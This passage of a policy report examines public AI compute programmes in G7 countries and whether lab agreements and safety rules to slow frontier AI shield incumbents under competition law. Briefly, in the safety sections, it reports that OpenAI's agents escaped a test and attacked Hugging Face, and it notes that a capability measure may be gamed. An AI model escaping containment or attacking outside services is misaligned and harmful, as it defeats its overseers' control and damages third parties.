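The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030 to 2035. As host, France is forecasting the success of its own initiative, and the companies have not yet said how much they will invest. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion. RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* reports that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten estimated that Europe needs to invest about €150 billion a year until 2030. The 30 projects equal about 2% of that annual amount. The participants plan to meet again in January 2027, when they are supposed to settle the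 investments.

The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could buy shares in European companies that work on AI, chips or satellite connections. Participants in Paris supported a €50 billion European fund for strategic technologies. A European fund could invest in the most promising company in any member state, whereas national funds tend to support companies at home. But member states would probably argue over where it invested, as they do over the gigafactories.

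Several speakers in Paris wanted Europe to concentrate on using AI in industry. They have reason to, because European organisations, including British ones, produced only two notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Stanford University figures cited by RTVE. A carmaker with decades of engineering data could build tools that OpenAI can't easily copy. But if those tools ran on an American model, the carmaker could still lose them to an export ban. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told the summit that Europe has two years to build the computing infrastructure it needs to train its own models.

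### Britain, Japan and the United States

The British, Japanese and American governments also pay for compute. The table describes a leading programme in each country as it stood at the end of 2025.

| | Programme | Public money | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers in Bristol | £225 million | 5,448 from Nvidia | Opened in July 2025 |
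| Japan | Subsidies for five companies that rent out AI compute | Up to ¥72.5 billion | Mostly from Nvidia | Awarded in April 2024 |
| United States | Solstice, a supercomputer for government scientists in Illinois | Shared with Nvidia and Oracle, no total announced | 100,000 from Nvidia | Announced in October 2025 |

Britain's machine is for research, while Japan's subsidies help companies such as Sakura Internet compete with large American cloud providers. The American government wants Solstice to speed up science. It does not need Solstice to protect it from foreign suppliers, because the leading companies are already within its jurisdiction.

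### How small the public programmes are

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. The sovereign data centres that Canada's partners have proposed for 2030 would together be about 10 percent smaller than Colossus 2 was in 2026.

European gigafactories are harder to compare because officials give their size in chips, not megawatts. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need 180 megawatts, about a fifth of Colossus 2. All seven would need 1,260 megawatts, a third more than Colossus 2. At the same rate, Colossus 2 could power about 100 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, and Isambard-AI's chips are an older type.

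Von der Leyen said in Paris that Europe has only 5 percent of the world's computing power, and that the gigafactories would raise its share. That share will rise only if European capacity grows faster than capacity elsewhere. Tripling European capacity in six years, the goal of the Cloud and AI Development Act, means growth of about 20 percent a year. If world capacity doubled every two years, it would be eight times as large after six, and Europe's share would fall from 5 percent to just under 2 percent.

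The gap in spending is similar. The hoped-for €30 billion for gigafactories, spread over several years, is about a twentieth of what the five largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026 alone.

### What a modest amount of compute can do

Supporters of public compute can reply that a government does not need to match xAI to get what it wants, an argument that is strongest for research. Suppose a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2025, and each of Isambard-AI's chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Training the model there would take more than seven years. A model needing a hundredth as much computation would take 27 days. University researchers could therefore use the machine to study how training methods affect a model's behaviour, though not to reproduce a frontier model.

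A gigafactory would have 100,000 newer chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, and could train the same frontier model in about 58 days. Frontier models will have advanced by the time it opens, and many customers will have to share its chips, but a European developer could still train a strong model on it.

Public services need relatively little compute for now. If a million officials each used 20,000 tokens a day and a chip could process 2,000 tokens a second, about 120 chips running around the clock could handle the average load, and perhaps 600 would cover the busiest hours. AI agents could quickly raise demand because they use many more tokens. If they increased use a hundredfold, the same officials would need 60,000 chips, more than half of a gigafactory's chips.

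The argument about bargaining power is weaker. A ministry that can move its work to a public machine can refuse a cloud company's price increase, but only if the machine has room and the ministry has already adapted its software. Businesses that can't use the machine don't benefit, because a few thousand public chips won't lower cloud computing prices for a whole country.

A small reserve of computing power is more useful against a sudden cut-off. A hospital system might need only a tenth of its usual compute to keep its most urgent services running on an open model.

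### Whether the money ends up with Nvidia

The programmes reduce dependence on American cloud companies but add to demand for American chips. The EU signed letters of intent for Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, and the Commission presents the letters as part of a trade agreement with the United States. Cohere has promised C$1.7 billion for computing infrastructure. If chips made up 60 percent of the cost, about C$1 billion would go to chipmakers, most of it probably to Nvidia, a Cohere shareholder.

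The public programmes are too small to be the main source of Nvidia's market power, and a government that refused to buy Nvidia's chips would mostly hurt its own researchers. Owning chips gives a country more protection than renting them, because installed chips would keep working after an export ban. That protection fades over several years as the chips fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

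Governments could try to build alternatives further up the supply chain, as Akimitsu suggests, but a new chip industry would take far longer to build than a data centre. ASML is Europe's best counterweight for now, though it is under American pressure too. At the Paris summit, Jetten criticised the MATCH Act, a proposed American law that would make allies follow US restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

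### Whether subsidies reward the companies that are already large

Spain's bid for a gigafactory includes the bank Santander, the telecoms company Telefónica and the construction group ACS, as well as the smaller AI company Multiverse Computing. Few start-ups could join such a project without large partners, because private investors must provide about two-thirds of the money.

Large owners are not necessarily a problem if small customers can rent the chips on fair terms. A new data centre owned by Telefónica gives a start-up in Barcelona one more place to rent them. But the owners could reserve the best capacity for themselves, as a large cloud company might favour its own AI developer. Governments will pay for part of the capacity in advance, so they could insist that a share go to small companies at published prices.

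Subsidising the buyers of compute can also benefit the sellers. Suppose a country has a fixed supply of chips, and start-ups will rent all of them at €2 an hour but not at a higher price. If the government gives start-ups €1 for every hour they rent, they can pay €3, and competition for the chips pushes the price up to that level. The cloud companies then receive the whole subsidy, and the start-ups get no more computing time than before. If the cloud companies had plenty of idle chips, the price would barely rise and the start-ups would keep most of the subsidy.

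This is a good reason to pay for new computing capacity as well as subsidise demand, as Canada does. But subsidies can help start-ups with their computing bills quickly, while Canada's supercomputer may not be available until 2031, so the sellers of computing power benefit first.

### Whether a champion becomes a monopoly at home

Cohere is tiny compared with OpenAI, so its purchase of Aleph Alpha barely changes the world market. The market for sensitive government contracts is much smaller. If Germany let only four suppliers bid for them, each with a quarter of the business, the concentration index would be 2,500. If two of them merged and kept their customers, it would rise to 3,750. Stricter rules on who counts as a trusted supplier give each remaining supplier more power over the state.

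Canada's government is about to become a shareholder in Cohere, a company it also regulates. In 2024, it promised Cohere up to C$240 million for compute. In 2025, it signed an agreement with the company to look for uses of AI in public services, as Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports. An official who thought a competitor's product was better, or that Cohere's model was unsafe, might hesitate to act if doing so would lower the value of the government's shares. Critics of American AI companies worry about this kind of closeness to the state.

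Public ownership could still be better than a grant, because taxpayers share in the profits if the company succeeds. Without government help, Cohere might well move to the United States or sell itself to an American company, leaving Canada with no large developer. According to the national strategy, nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters abroad. Sean Mullin of the University of Toronto's Munk School does not expect Cohere to replace the American giants but thinks Canada and Europe need options, according to Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*.

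That argument is a stronger case for keeping Cohere in business than for giving it every contract. Canada could let Mistral and other companies from allied countries bid against it, and the Sovereign Technology Alliance is meant to open up procurement in this way. A Canadian ministry could then drop a poor domestic supplier without returning to an American one. Governments may find this hard to accept, since a German company that wins a Canadian contract creates fewer Canadian jobs than a Canadian one would.

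### The "American AI stack"

The American government wants other countries to build their AI on American technology. An executive order of July 2025 invited companies to form groups that would sell a complete package abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Scott describes this as an often publicly financed effort to win over countries that might otherwise buy from Chinese companies.

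The policy does little about market power, because the sellers would mostly be the companies that already lead each layer. A country with no AI industry might still get a working system sooner and more cheaply than if it built its own, and American companies might compete for the contract. But if the same group supplied the chips, the cloud and the models, the buyer would find it hard to replace any one of them.

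The American offer competes directly with G7 allies' own plans. If American financing makes a package 10 percent cheaper, a Canadian ministry has to pay a larger premium to buy at home, and Cohere finds it harder to win customers abroad. The Canadian strategy says that dependence on foreign models can create "potential points of leverage". That leverage is much of the export policy's appeal to Washington.

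The American government has bought 10 percent of a national champion, the chipmaker Intel. Canada's strategy cites the United States, France and Japan as precedents for government stakes in technology companies.

The allies are buying part of the American AI stack and refusing the rest. The gigafactories would use American processors, but European consortia would run the data centres, and customers could choose European or open models.

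## Whether safety rules and agreements among AI labs protect the leaders

Canada and the EU are funding new AI developers to increase competition with the leading American labs. G7 governments also want developers to take more care with the most capable models, and the two aims can conflict. Safety testing costs money that a newcomer may not have. If the leading labs agree among themselves to slow down, the agreement may reduce competition as well as risk.

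### The proposals to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, agreements with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

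On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

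OpenAI's proposed limits would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gave it a one-in-four chance would score 4. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who had suggested the measure a week earlier, accepts that it is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores and that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

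Hours before OpenAI's post, Amodei had published a plan that relied on legislation instead of an agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the plan's main elements, including risk assessments before training, independent tests, and government power to block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

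Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a lab could stay within the limit while its models kept getting more powerful.

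### What competition law says about agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply two main tests. They usually do not examine the effects of agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output before condemning them. They judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it.

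An agreement between AI labs to delay better models could count as a restriction of output, and the law has reason to be suspicious of it. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to spend $5 billion each instead, neither loses customers and each makes $5 billion more in profit, but customers wait longer for better models. The agreement could look the same whether the labs wanted to save money or prevent a disaster.

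The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development, or investment". An agreement is exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that the Commission can treat an agreement about technology as a cartel even without price fixing. However, the carmakers' agreement made pollution worse, whereas a safety pause is meant to prevent harm.

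Felstead's analysis of American law separates several kinds of safety cooperation.

| What the labs do | Legal risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or share reports of incidents | Low |
| Exchange release dates or pricing plans along with safety research | Higher, because it could help them coordinate |
| Pause individually, without any agreement | Low |
| Sign a contract to pause whenever one lab's model fails a test | High |
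| Hire the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one fails | Significant, though an independent auditor may persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |

The safest kind of cooperation among AI labs already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, but this kind of testing does little to slow any lab down.

A 1993 American law protects some joint research by requiring courts to weigh its benefits. Participants who register can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers, under a transparent process that others can review. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the existing protections as only partial.

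Sharing information can protect the leaders too. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly cooperating to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. An American antitrust official said the government monitored such matters but would not discuss the case, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Cheap copies help keep prices down, so this cooperation could hurt customers even though it does not restrict what the three companies sell.

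### What competition officials said in September 2026

Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, responded on 15 September that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it.

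Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to helping. He said the administration was considering whether to extend its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to threats from AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that any leading lab that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked.

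Former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor, said competition law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. This is largely true of sharing information about dangers. But slowing frontier AI would require agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the cybersecurity guidance does not necessarily cover them.

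Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, spoke in New York on the same day as Woodward. She said a main aim of enforcement was to stop large technology companies from extending their past dominance into AI, according to the European Commission. Perlman (2026) reports that she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Neither remark shows how the Commission would treat a pause for safety.

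AI companies kept seeking protection from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt in Congress. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to discuss safety.

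Guidance from officials would not stop private lawsuits. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September over an alleged pact to slow development. The public endorsements of Amodei's essay may help the plaintiff argue there was an agreement, but companies can support the same policy without agreeing to carry it out together.

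### What safety rules cost a small developer

A law can require a pause without creating a cartel, but it can still favour large companies. If audits, risk reports and resident evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a leader with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it on them. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 percent, which could easily turn a profit into a loss.

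Delays are also harder on small firms. If a start-up with one product has to give the government a new model 30 days before selling it, the company must pay its staff and rent its chips for a month without any income from that model. Google can sell its older models in the meantime, and it also has income from its search engine.

Legislators can exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the example above, a company at that threshold would spend 4 percent of its revenue on compliance. But an exemption can discourage companies just below the threshold from growing. A company whose revenue grew from $495 million to $510 million would gain $15 million and have to spend $20 million on compliance. Phasing in the duties would reduce this problem.

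The threshold at which safety rules apply can matter as much as the rules themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of lobbying for a law that would cover models trained with 10²⁵ calculations. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, frontier models use about 10²⁷, so the law would also cover models trained with a hundredth as much computation. Sacks warned that a start-up that only adapted an open-weight model of that size could face all the same duties.

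The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that adapts a model as its developer only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used for the original. A start-up that used a hundredth of the original's computing power to adapt a model would generally not count as its developer. Legislators can therefore solve the problem Sacks describes without giving up the threshold.

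Privacy law provides some evidence that compliance costs can increase concentration. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and other technology. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors and were more likely to drop small ones. The market became 17 percent more concentrated, though most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year. AI safety rules might have a smaller effect if they covered only a handful of rich companies, or a more lasting one if they stopped newcomers from entering.

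### Rules made with the leading companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how the leading AI companies can help set the rules. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it relies mainly on self-regulation. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies expect minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

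These commitments cost the signatories little relative to their revenue. No small developer or company from another G7 country signed the accord, but it may affect such companies anyway. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Justice Department cited the accord in guidance on how it expects businesses in general to control their use of AI. Prosecutors, insurers and customers could gradually come to expect all businesses to meet a standard that six companies accepted voluntarily.

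Altman has suggested that talks on perplexity could further the accord's goals. But the accord would not legalize an agreement to slow down, because a moral commitment is not a legal requirement. Companies that agreed on limits under it could still face claims under the Sherman Act and, if the agreement restricted competition in Europe, Article 101.

Informal controls can be a barrier to entry too. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models amount to a licensing system. Under a published law, a newcomer would know which models needed approval and how long it would take. Under the informal system, a company with good contacts in Washington has an advantage.

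The June restrictions fell on two of the leaders, which suggests that the system doesn't simply serve them. Anthropic's attempts to shape a formal law are better evidence that it does. Safety advocates called the company's draft bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), while Sacks complained that Anthropic wanted to cover too many developers. A law with wide coverage and light duties could suit a leader because it would inconvenience small rivals while requiring little of the leader.

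Critics of the industry's proposals often have commercial interests as well. Aidan Gomez, who objected that a few companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", runs Cohere, which competes with them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. That is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it does not show that a slower pace would be wrong.

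### Whether competition makes labs less careful

The main argument for some coordination is that a lab bears most of the cost of its own caution. If the lab delays a model for two months to make it safer, it may lose customers to a rival, while most of the benefit of avoiding a serious accident goes to other people. Each lab may then release its models sooner than it would if it knew the others would wait. Felstead calls the result a race to the bottom.

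OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. In September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to A News. OpenAI also did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards. But the pause, like Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, shows that a company can slow down without its rivals' agreement. Neither company has shown how much longer it would have waited if its rivals had done the same.

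The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is weaker evidence. It happened during an intense race, but a lab without competitors could also have made a mistake in its testing. Government laboratories have had serious accidents without any pressure to win customers.

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei says that when new employees join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice (thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This is an anecdote from an interested party, but the effect is plausible when skilled researchers are scarce. It is weaker for precautions that employees and customers cannot see.

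A limit on capability might reduce the leaders' advantage. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in May. If the leaders had then stopped advancing for eight months and DeepSeek had kept improving at the same rate, it would have caught up, and customers could have chosen between similar models on price. The leaders would still have had their users, cloud contracts and places on people's phones.

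If the limit applied only to American companies, Chinese developers could overtake them, but if it applied to everyone, nobody could overtake the leaders and advantages in distribution would matter more. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the technology altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime. A limit on only the most capable models would be easier to enforce because few organisations have enough chips to train one, but it would still need inspectors whom the companies and governments on both sides trusted.

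For G7 governments, a law that covers only the most capable models is a safer way to slow development than an agreement among the companies that make them. A legislature can hear from small developers and foreign customers before it sets a limit, and courts can review how officials apply it. Governments could also pay to test newcomers' models, so that start-ups could show their models were safe without having a leader's revenue.
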